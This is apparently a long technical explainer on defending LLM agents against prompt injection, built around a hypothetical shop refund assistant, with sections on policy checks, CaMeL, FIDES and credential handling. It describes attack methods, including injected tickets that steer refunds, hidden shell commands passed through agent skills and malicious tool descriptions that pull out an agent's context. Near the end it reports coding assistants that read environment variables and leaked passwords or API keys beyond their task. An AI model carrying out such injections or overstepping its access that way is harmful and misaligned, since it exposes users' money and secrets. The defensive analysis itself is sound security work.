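Later Claude models did better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

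The improvement extends to cheaper models, which a shop might well choose for routine tickets. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported such a gain for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures from 7 October, which gave GPT-6 Sol 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 still worked. That rate cannot be compared with Gray Swan's 2.0%, because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts were different.

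Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also appears hard to attack. PromptArmor, which sells security services, says that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of attacks on long business tasks is the only one known to have succeeded against that model. It also reports successful attacks on leading models from every other provider. If PromptArmor is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted the other benchmarks that researchers tried on it but was still vulnerable to a new set of attacks.

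### How far to rely on the model

People who think that model resistance now matters can point to changes in training as well as test scores. Nasr and colleagues criticised training on fixed attacks, and noted that in image recognition, training had produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks throughout. OpenAI has moved in that direction. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company uses to find weaknesses in its models and make them more resistant. According to OpenAI, its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests.

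Imperfect layers can add up to good protection. The hypothetical filter above let 5 of 100 hostile documents through. If the model then resisted 97.13% of those, the expected rate would be about one successful attack per seven million documents. Many businesses would accept that risk for an assistant that answers questions about deliveries.

This multiplication works only if the filter and the model fail independently. An adaptive attacker will look for a text that defeats both, and Nasr and colleagues found such texts even when they combined several defences. For this reason, David C wants developers to put most of their effort into fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to distrust any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection. Rahman and Kim likewise conclude that security should not depend on the acting model's judgment. OpenAI has made progress, but it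 acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Much of this disagreement stems from differences in how often an attacker can try and what each attempt reveals. Someone who plants text in a product review may never learn whether the assistant read it, so ready-made attacks are a fair model of that threat. A dishonest customer can send ticket after ticket and see at once whether a refund arrives, which is much closer to the conditions in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The shop can make this harder by limiting tickets per account and withholding the reason for a rejection. It can also watch for failed tool calls, which David C recommends because attackers usually need practice and their early failures may expose them.

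A resistant model is therefore worth paying for, and for low-stakes tasks it may be most of the protection an application needs. But its resistance is a weak basis for deciding how much money or data the assistant can access. A 2% failure rate might cost the shop an occasional $40 if the payment software caps each refund at the price of the order. Without that cap, the loss would depend on what the attacker asked for.

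## Limiting and checking tool calls

A cap on refunds works even if an injection has manipulated the model's output. The cap is a *policy check*, a fixed rule that allows or refuses an action and that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Web developers assume that visitors can alter anything their browsers send, so their servers check every form. Software that carries out tool calls should check them just as strictly, even though they come from the shop's own assistant, because whoever wrote a ticket may in effect have chosen the values in a refund call.

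### Giving the assistant less to misuse

*Least privilege* is an old rule of computer security that each program should get only the permissions its task requires. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, applied it to agents in a Korean column on AI and law. He recommends separating permission to view records from permission to change them, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. An agent that summarises documents, for example, does not need to hold every customer's data or send files to arbitrary addresses.

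The shop's payment company probably offers an interface that can issue refunds, charge cards and change the account that receives the shop's income. A hurried developer might give the model all of it as one tool. A safer tool would only refund orders. An even safer one could accept just an order number, while the software looks up the price and refunds the card used for the purchase. The model then can't refund $400 on a $40 kettle or choose a different card, because the call has no field for the amount or the card. The drawback is that this tool can't make partial refunds, so a customer who deserves $8 back for a missing lid would have to wait for an employee.

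The account that a tool logs in with should have the same limits. If the order lookup connects to the database with a read-only account, a mistake in the tool's code can't let an attacker change prices.

### One refund call, check by check

Suppose the shop wants the assistant to handle partial refunds, so it keeps an amount field. It also offers store credit instead of a card refund. The customer with the cracked kettle asks for her money back, and the model writes a refund call with her order number, an amount of $40, the reason "damaged" and the destination "original card". The software could check the call as follows, with limits invented for this example.

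| Check | Question | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does this task need the refund tool? | Yes, because she opened the ticket with the refund form |
| Schema | Does the call contain the right fields in the right form? | Yes: eight digits, a dollar amount, and a reason and destination from the menus |
| Values | Are these particular values permitted? | Yes: the order is hers, she paid $40 and has had no earlier refund |
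| User's rights | May this user request this action? | Yes, because customers have 30 days and the order is 12 days old |
| Rate | Is the number of refunds normal? | Yes: it is her first this year, and the shop is below its hourly limit |
| Approval | Does a person have to agree? | No, because the amount is under $100 |

Human approval comes last so that employees see only calls that have passed every other check.

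The tool check has to depend on something that untrusted text can't change. If the model decides what the task is after reading a ticket, an injection can redefine the task. The software can instead determine the task from the form the customer opened or the button an employee pressed. When an employee presses "summarise today's tickets", the software can offer the model only tools for reading tickets, so a refund call fails whatever the tickets contain.

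A *schema* is a machine-readable description of a valid call that lists its fields, their types and their limits. A strict schema rejects any field it doesn't list. Many model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema, which prevents malformed calls but doesn't make the values more trustworthy.

For example, a dishonest customer might submit a ticket that steers the model into refunding a stranger's $400 coffee machine as store credit to the customer's own account. The order number has eight digits, the amount matches the price, and the reason and destination are allowed options. The call passes the schema, which specifies the format of an order number but not who owns the order. The values check then blocks the call because the order's owner is not the logged-in customer.

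This comparison works only if the software takes the customer's identity from the login session. If the call had a field for the customer's account number, the model would fill it in, and the ticket could influence which number it entered. Tymshare's operating system had a similar flaw because it checked the compiler's access to the billing file instead of the user's. Lee points out that a successful login doesn't prove the company permits the task, because an attacker can misuse an account the company properly gave to its agent.

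Emailed tickets are harder to check because the sender hasn't logged in and can forge the address. The shop could reply with a link where the customer must log in before any refund. Employees may be allowed to see and refund every order, so an ownership check stops nothing in their sessions, and the limits on tools and rates matter more.

Other tools need their own rules for values. An email tool might be allowed to send messages only to the address on the customer's account. A tool that opens files should work out where a path leads before comparing it with the permitted folder, because a path that begins inside the folder can end outside it. That check would not have protected Tymshare's billing file, which was inside the permitted folder, so some rules have to name the exact file.

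Rate limits contain the damage when every other check has failed. If the shop normally refunds about $800 an hour, it might set a ceiling of $2,000 an hour. An attacker who got around the other checks could then take at most $16,000 in an eight-hour night. The shop should limit total refunds across all accounts as well as refunds to each customer, or the attacker could open more accounts to get more money. An attacker could also use up the ceiling to block honest refunds, so the software should queue refunds above the ceiling for staff to review.

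These checks do not show whether the kettle was cracked. They also can't distinguish a permitted value that the customer supplied from the same value planted in a product review. Making that distinction requires tracking where each value came from.

### Why arguments should not pass through a shell

Some tools work by starting another program. Developers often do this through a *shell*, which reads a line of text, works out which commands it contains and runs them. Certain characters make the shell run an additional command, even if they appear where a date or a city name should be. It is safer to start the program directly and pass its arguments as a list. The operating system then delivers each argument as plain text, much as a parameterised query keeps a surname separate from a database command.

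Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for accidental flaws in *skills*, which are installable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. In March 2026 they collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry. Automated tools flagged 848 skills in which input from the agent might reach code that runs commands, and manual review confirmed the flaw in 315 of them.

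A flaw in the code is dangerous only if an attacker's text can reach it through the agent. To test whether it could, Li and colleagues ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live GPT-4o mini agent that had a tool for running shell commands. The agent processed outside content with a harmless test command hidden in one field. Some versions of the content also told the agent to pass the field on unchanged.

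The agent executed the hidden command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, it copied the attacker's text into its own command line, so its shell ran the command before the skill started. Manual review had found no real flaw in 56 of the 97 skills, so a developer could have inspected those skills carefully and still been exposed.

The researchers then ran the 97 skills again, first with the shell and then with the agent required to supply a list of arguments. The hidden command ran for 92 skills with the shell but only 10 with the argument list, and all 10 had a confirmed flaw in their own code. Attacks therefore reached a flaw in the skill itself in at least 5.0% of the original 200. The share could be higher, because missing software stopped the test command in another 18 skills after the input had reached the risky code. A scanner had already flagged all 200 skills,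 so neither percentage can be applied to the whole registry.

The model was an unreliable filter. In a smaller pilot study, it tended to rewrite ordinary-language values, such as a destination city, and the hidden command ran in none of nine such trials. But it copied web addresses and dates unchanged, and an explicit instruction in the outside content could stop it from rewriting values. GPT-4o, the larger model, refused values that were recognisably code but passed on those that looked like normal arguments. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking arguments at the point where the skill receives them. The instructions in 81 flagged skills increased the risk by telling the agent to pass user input or outside content to the vulnerable script.

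These models are old, and a current one might refuse more of the hidden commands. The exact rates would change, but a shell interprets the same characters the same way whichever model wrote them. The shop's assistant doesn't need a shell, so its developer can leave it out. Running commands is much of a coding agent's job, however. Its developer can still start skills with argument lists, but has to rely on restrictions on the surrounding machine for the rest.

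The study also suggests that, when repair time is limited, fixing how a skill handles its arguments would usually do more good than updating every component on a scanner's list. About half of the skills whose outside components the researchers could identify used a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those skills. By contrast, when the researchers fed hostile input directly to 22 skills with flaws in their own code, 21 attacks worked.

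### Tool names and descriptions

A model chooses a tool by its name and description, so an outside supplier who writes them can influence the choice. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious tool's name and description can be enough to make an agent select the tool and send it the agent's context as arguments. The researchers obtained user prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools this way. The user first has to install the malicious tool, but public directories make it easy to do so by accident.

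The defences that Jia and colleagues tested were insufficient. Some classified tools as malicious or harmless from their text, which is difficult when a description contains no openly hostile instruction. Others trained the model to resist manipulation, which often made it worse at choosing legitimate tools. Restricting a malicious tool's access to files would not help either, because the agent gives it the data.

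A schema written by the shop's developer should help more. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes. If the software rejects everything else, the call has no field that could hold a conversation. This protection is weaker for a translation tool, which needs free text.

The developer can also replace a supplier's tool description with a plainer one and keep a copy of the approved text. Software can then disable the tool if the supplier's description changes, as the random-facts server's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. This check does not catch a description that was already malicious when the developer approved it.

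### When a person has to approve

Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's August study refused the dangerous command. One possible cause is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones, though some testers may not have understood the command.

Adding more approvers is a poor remedy. If two people with the same 13.6% refusal rate had reviewed the command independently, at least one would have refused it about 25% of the time. It would take about 15 reviewers to match the 89% that Anthropic calculated for its automatic check. An employee responsible for the shop's money may well be more careful than a paid tester, but colleagues who trust one another's judgement are less independent than this calculation assumes.

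Asking an employee to approve fewer requests is more promising. If the shop issues 200 refunds a day, reviewing each for one minute takes more than three hours, and nearly all will be genuine. If the employee reviews only refunds over $100, and there are ten of those a day, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. A dishonest customer who learns of the threshold will ask for $99, so the shop still needs the checks on ownership and rate for small refunds.

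The approval screen should use the shop's records to show who placed the order, what they paid, any earlier refunds and where the money will go. The model's explanation is less reliable because it may repeat the attacker's story more convincingly. The ticket can appear beside the information from the records, clearly labelled as the customer's words.

Each approval should also cover only one exact call. If the model rewrites the call after an employee approves a $120 refund, the values may change, so the software should store and run the call the employee saw. Blanket approval for "refunds on this ticket" would let an injection use the employee's consent for a different refund. Lee also advises companies to record who approved each important action and to prepare a way to disconnect an agent immediately.

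Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, expensive or hard to reverse. For routine refunds, a fixed rule costs less than human review and avoids reviewer fatigue.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after hijacking one of its AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new computer and new credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September, a fake recruiter got a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days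 later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals.

A wallet's private key is the secret that authorises payments from it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said the company had found no evidence of a leaked key. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that could sign them. Like the $400 refund, the withdrawals were valid in form, but nobody entitled to approve them had done so.

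The attackers drained 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, too fast for a person to intervene. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reported that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. An automatic ceiling on total withdrawals, enforced by a system that the attackers did not control, could have limited the loss.

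The published accounts only outline the AI tool's role and do not establish that the attackers used prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer may not need it, because they can instruct the tool as that employee. A check on the user's rights would then pass. The remaining protection would come from limiting what the tool can do for any employee and requiring a second person, on another computer, to approve access to a colleague's machine.

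Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that only the hijacked tool was new. The other steps used a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised attackers' use of AI, which he said was "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

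Zhao's general claim may be true without explaining this theft. The FBI blames a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reported that security experts believe such hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. Lee, writing before Binance released its findings, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools but noted that nobody had confirmed it. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blamed employees' use of AI to write code. The engineer whose computer was infected in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement. But the same advertisement could have infected someone installing any other program, and Binance replaced that computer months before the theft.

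Segal's account fits the public evidence best, because the hijacked internal tool is the only use of AI that Binance's investigation is known to have found. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. New credentials will limit a future attacker only if they have narrower permissions than the old ones.

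## Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

A policy check runs only after the model has proposed a refund call, and an attacker's text may have prompted that proposal. Developers can also design an application so that untrusted text cannot add an action, even when the model follows injected instructions.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the rule behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current models. An agent with a narrow job can meet it, if its developer accepts that it will be useless for other jobs.

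### Patterns that limit what a text can influence

The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. The shop's list might include sending a link to the customer's last order, opening the password page and starting a return. An injection in a ticket could make the model choose the wrong action, but only from this list. An injection in a courier's note would have no effect because the model never reads the note. This pattern removes most of the model's flexibility, since requests the developer did not foresee go unanswered.

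An agent can commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Instructions that an attacker puts in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but they can change the body of the email. The protection also depends on how much the planned tools can do. A file assistant that has committed to only searching for and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

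When a task involves many documents, a model call without tools can read each document alone and return an answer in a restricted form, such as a number or a yes or no, and other software can combine the answers. A resume with a hidden injection can still raise its own score, but it can't lower anyone else's. The shop could produce its daily ticket summary this way, so that an attacker's text no longer shares a context with other customers' complaints. The summary would have to be something like counts per category, because free-text answers could carry an injection to the model that combines them.

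The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, is more flexible. It gives the tools to a planning model that never receives untrusted content. A separate, quarantined model without tools processes that content. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a variable name. The planning model can use that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the address only when the call runs.

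Planning ahead doesn't protect against an attack in the request itself, because the planning model has to read the request. In the shop, the most likely attacker is the customer who writes the ticket, so the ticket can't serve as the request. An employee or the developer has to supply one, such as "answer this ticket", and the system treats the ticket as untrusted content. For chatbots that take requests directly from the public, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the fixed list. They also suggest deleting the customer's message from the context once the model has turned it into a database query, so that the message can't influence the reply.

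### How CaMeL works

Using two models is not quite enough. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong person even though its plan was sound. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism of his two-model pattern and called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

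CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set form, such as an email address.
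3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their records, so an address extracted from an email counts as untrusted because the email does.
4. Before each tool runs, a policy check receives the call, its values and their records, and allows or refuses it. A rule for email might require a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

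CaMeL's designers call the records capabilities. Unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe data and do not authorise anything until a policy refers to them.

The policy checks happen while the program is running, so a forbidden step near the end wastes all the work before it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, for example that someone must approve before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps and the planning model tries to repair the plan. Python is hard to analyse in advance, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) pointed out, so CaMeLoT excludes awkward constructs and approximates loops. As a result, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

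### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, has much the same purpose, but its model still chooses actions one at a time. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label says who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes the stricter label on each count. It is untrusted if any source was, and only people who could read every source may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

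{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The model's context has a label too. FIDES keeps the context trusted by hiding untrusted tool results in named variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. If the model needs a variable's contents to continue, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and policies may block its later tool calls. It can also ask a quarantined model a limited question about the contents. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on it.

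FIDES applies two basic policies. A consequential action may proceed only if everything that influenced the call was trusted, and data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A developer can require either or both for each tool.

### One ticket through the system

Suppose an employee, who is allowed to look up any order, asks the shop's assistant to answer a ticket about a late parcel. The plan is to read the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order, write a reply and email it to the address on the ticket writer's account.

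A dishonest customer could send a ticket with an injection that makes the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The labels would then change as follows.

| Step | Who may read the result, honest ticket | Who may read the result, dishonest ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Customer and staff | Customer and staff |
| Extract the order number | Customer and staff | Customer and staff |
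| Look up the order | Customer and staff | Staff only |
| Write the reply | Customer and staff | Staff only |
| Email the customer | Allowed | Refused |

The stranger and the staff may read the stranger's order, but the system found it using a number from the customer's ticket. Only the staff may read both the order and the ticket, so the system refuses to send the reply or asks the employee first. It does this without deciding whether the ticket is hostile, so it would treat an honest customer who mistyped her order number the same way.

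Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar case with no attacker. An agent answering a user's emails reads a preview of the quarterly sales figures from one colleague and a question about the figures from another. The labels stop the agent from sending the figures to the second colleague, who was not yet allowed to see them. If the first colleague had copied him in on the preview, the agent could send the same reply without needing anyone's approval.

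### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL is designed mainly to guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the choice and order of tool calls must follow a program written using only trusted information. An attacker's text may affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. Developers can also set data policies that limit where values may go.

FIDES guarantees that its policies catch direct flows of data, but information can still leak through the agent's choices. If the shop's assistant emailed a supplier only when a customer had ordered a baby monitor, the supplier would learn about the order even from a blank email. Costa and colleagues reply that preventing such leaks would mean banning almost every outgoing call once an agent has read private data, and they note that web browsers accept the same compromise. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026)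 object that the compromise is weakest in systems where data and instructions are interchangeable, because leaks through choices can be efficient there. Language-model agents fit that description fairly well. The objection matters most for short secrets such as passwords, which an agent that makes many observable choices could reveal piece by piece.

Both systems also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees do not cover malicious tool descriptions like those in *ContextLeak*.

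The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinated, another read a database and a third sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. Untrusted text never influenced the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator copied text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated them as a trusted request. An injection in the database then made the messaging agent send job applicants' data to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately.

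Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the repair with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and none with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can hardly show a benefit for the strongest models. The researchers caution that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger contests. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted although an untrusted condition determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Their own system inherits it, so the argument for the design holds only as far as the code implements that design.

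### False content within permitted actions

Labels don't stop a customer from lying about a cracked kettle. An email can also cause a quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent then delivers as planned. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a seller whose text leads a shopping agent to buy a counterfeit. The agent makes a purchase, as its user asked, but chooses the wrong product. They exclude this kind of manipulation from the attacks their system, Baya, is meant to prevent.

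Costa and colleagues answer that a developer can require the values used in an action to be trusted, as well as the decision to take it. That works for a bank account number, which the agent can take from the owner's records, but it can't work for a summary of emails from strangers. Separate processing helps somewhat, because a fake review then affects only the product it is about. The shop's remaining risk is mostly ordinary refund fraud, which its refund limits keep small.

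### Tasks completed and added cost

The first results for FIDES showed a large loss of usefulness. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark and measured the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
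| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With policies enabled, no attack in the benchmark achieved a forbidden result, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. But FIDES completed only about half as many banking and messaging tasks as that agent, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

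Better models have reduced the loss in task completion, but not eliminated it. In tests on managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Passing instructions and data separately lowered completion for those two by less than one further point. The researchers set no data policies; such policies would probably have blocked more tasks.

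Baya shows that planning first need not lower the completion rate. It writes a program for a web task before it opens the live site, and completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser agent. However, Chow and colleagues had first documented each website's functions by hand and written software for any that were missing from the site's own programming interface. An ordinary agent with access to such an interface completed 66.7%, so part of the improvement probably came from this preparation. Baya was also slower, averaging 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser agent and 87 for the agent with the interface.

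CaMeL and FIDES add calls to the quarantined model, though Willison notes that this model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model. CaMeL also needs a full description of what each tool returns, because the planning model must write code to process the results without access to them.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) respond more generally to the complaint about usefulness. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they let the unprotected agent act freely, while real products usually ask a person to approve consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the benchmark tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a new version that tells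 the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning, completed 59.1%.

This reply is fair for any application whose owner would otherwise require approvals. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so people may also make better decisions when they get fewer approval requests. The reply is less persuasive to someone who trusts a model that resists injection to act alone, as users of Claude Code's auto mode do.

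### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't plan its actions in advance for some requests. If a user asks an agent to open an email from her boss and do whatever it says, the actions have to depend on the email, and Baya does not support such tasks. How much this limitation matters depends on the kind of work. An analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such task in WebArena, a set of web tasks. In 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but more than 40% of its banking and messaging tasks, Costa and colleagues judged that the right actions or answer depended on what the agent read. Many of the banking failures came from requests to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to block.

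A fixed list of options can make some of these tasks possible again. The shop's quarantined model could sort each ticket as a delivery question, a refund request or something else, and the plan could contain a branch for each, with the last sending the ticket to an employee. A dishonest customer could choose the branch, much as he could by filling in a form, but could not add a new one.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an injection in the text, PRUDENTIA treats it as trusted in every later step. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that users approve the right things, and they left it to future work to design approval screens that attackers can't manipulate. For payments, approving each exact call is still safer.

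### Writing the policies and using the systems

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and that a main limitation is the need to write and maintain policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can think through such rules, because he has trouble with them himself. He hopes for good defaults. *SPA* (2026) presents a system for agents that keep information between requests. It says that when designs keep richer records than simple labels, their guarantees depend on someone having written a correct and complete policy for every tool.

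A sensible policy can still fail in the shop's example. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the recipients may read it or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context, and a sample policy from Microsoft for posting in Teams does the same. The second condition lets users share private data on purpose. But because the employee asked the assistant to answer the ticket, that condition could also let the assistant send the stranger's order. To prevent this, the shop would have to always require the check on recipients.

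Developers can already try these designs. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. The article recommends FIDES for agents that combine outside content with powerful tools, and ordinary tool calls when the worst result is a wrong answer. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI, but only some tools have policies. *Flowsh* (2026) extends labels to the command shell, which coding agents need, unlike the shop's assistant.

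The default labels can mark untrusted text as trusted, so they are worth checking before anyone relies on them. GitHub's MCP server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, although an employee may have pasted a stranger's bug report there. The Agent Framework treats data as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool it came from. If the shop forgot to label its ticket reader, the assistant would treat every ticket as the shop's own text. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

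## Keeping credentials away from the model

Labels limit where an agent can send the data it has read. A simpler protection works for passwords and API keys, because the model never needs to read them. The *model runtime* is the process or machine that runs the model's code or code that the model writes. If a secret is in neither the context nor the model runtime, the model can't repeat it, even when an injection succeeds.

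The model can copy a key from its context into an answer. Keeping the key only in the runtime does not rule this out, because an agent that can run commands may still find it and bring it into the context. Telling the model to keep the key confidential is a poor substitute for keeping it out of both places, since that rule only slightly reduced leaks from GPT-4o in Rahman and Kim's tests.

### How secrets reach the context and the runtime

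Developers often put secrets in the context themselves because they want the agent to work. A developer might paste a successful payment request into the system prompt for the agent to copy, and leave the real key in it. Coding agents also read instruction files, in which developers describe a project. Radware's *The New .env* measured how often these files expose live keys in repositories, the shared folders where developers keep code. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. According to Radware, developers put the real key in these files because a placeholder doesn't work, and then leave it there.

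Configuration files can also expose credentials. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* reports that the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on GitHub. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) covered 14 popular AI tools and found that many store credentials unencrypted in predictable places in the user's home folder. According to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026), its NemoClaw software also stores them unencrypted and relies on file permissions to protect them. Those permissions keep out other users of the machine, but not programs running under the owner's account. Docker notes that a coding agent typically runs with its user's own permissions and credentials.

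When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in a settings file, along with any password in it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reported that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in the repositories' histories, shared settings and saved agent conversations. Even security professionals can make this mistake. ironPeak published an account by one who had added a settings file containing database passwords and API keys to a repository.

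Environment variables spread secrets further because each *child process* (a program started by another program) normally inherits a copy of all of them. Deleting a variable from the application afterwards does not remove the copies. Malware also looks for secrets in these variables. Sonar analysed an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud that searches for more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations.

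The developer can instead start each program with only the variables it needs, which would keep the payment key away from the shop's help-page search. Some agents have a setting for this. Datadog describes one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lists the variables to forward to a local MCP server.

### Leaks without an attacker

Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported in November on an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. Across ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and access tokens for HR systems. Udinmwen says agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so correcting the assistant in one session may not prevent a repeat in the next. If the assistant had run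 without those variables and files, the same search would have found no credentials to leak.

Knostic, a security vendor, describes a similar accident involving its chief executive, Gadi Evron. Claude Code put his API key for Google's Gemini in a test file and uploaded the file to a project. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Both companies sell protection against such accidents, and Cyera's count does not show how often agents cause damage.

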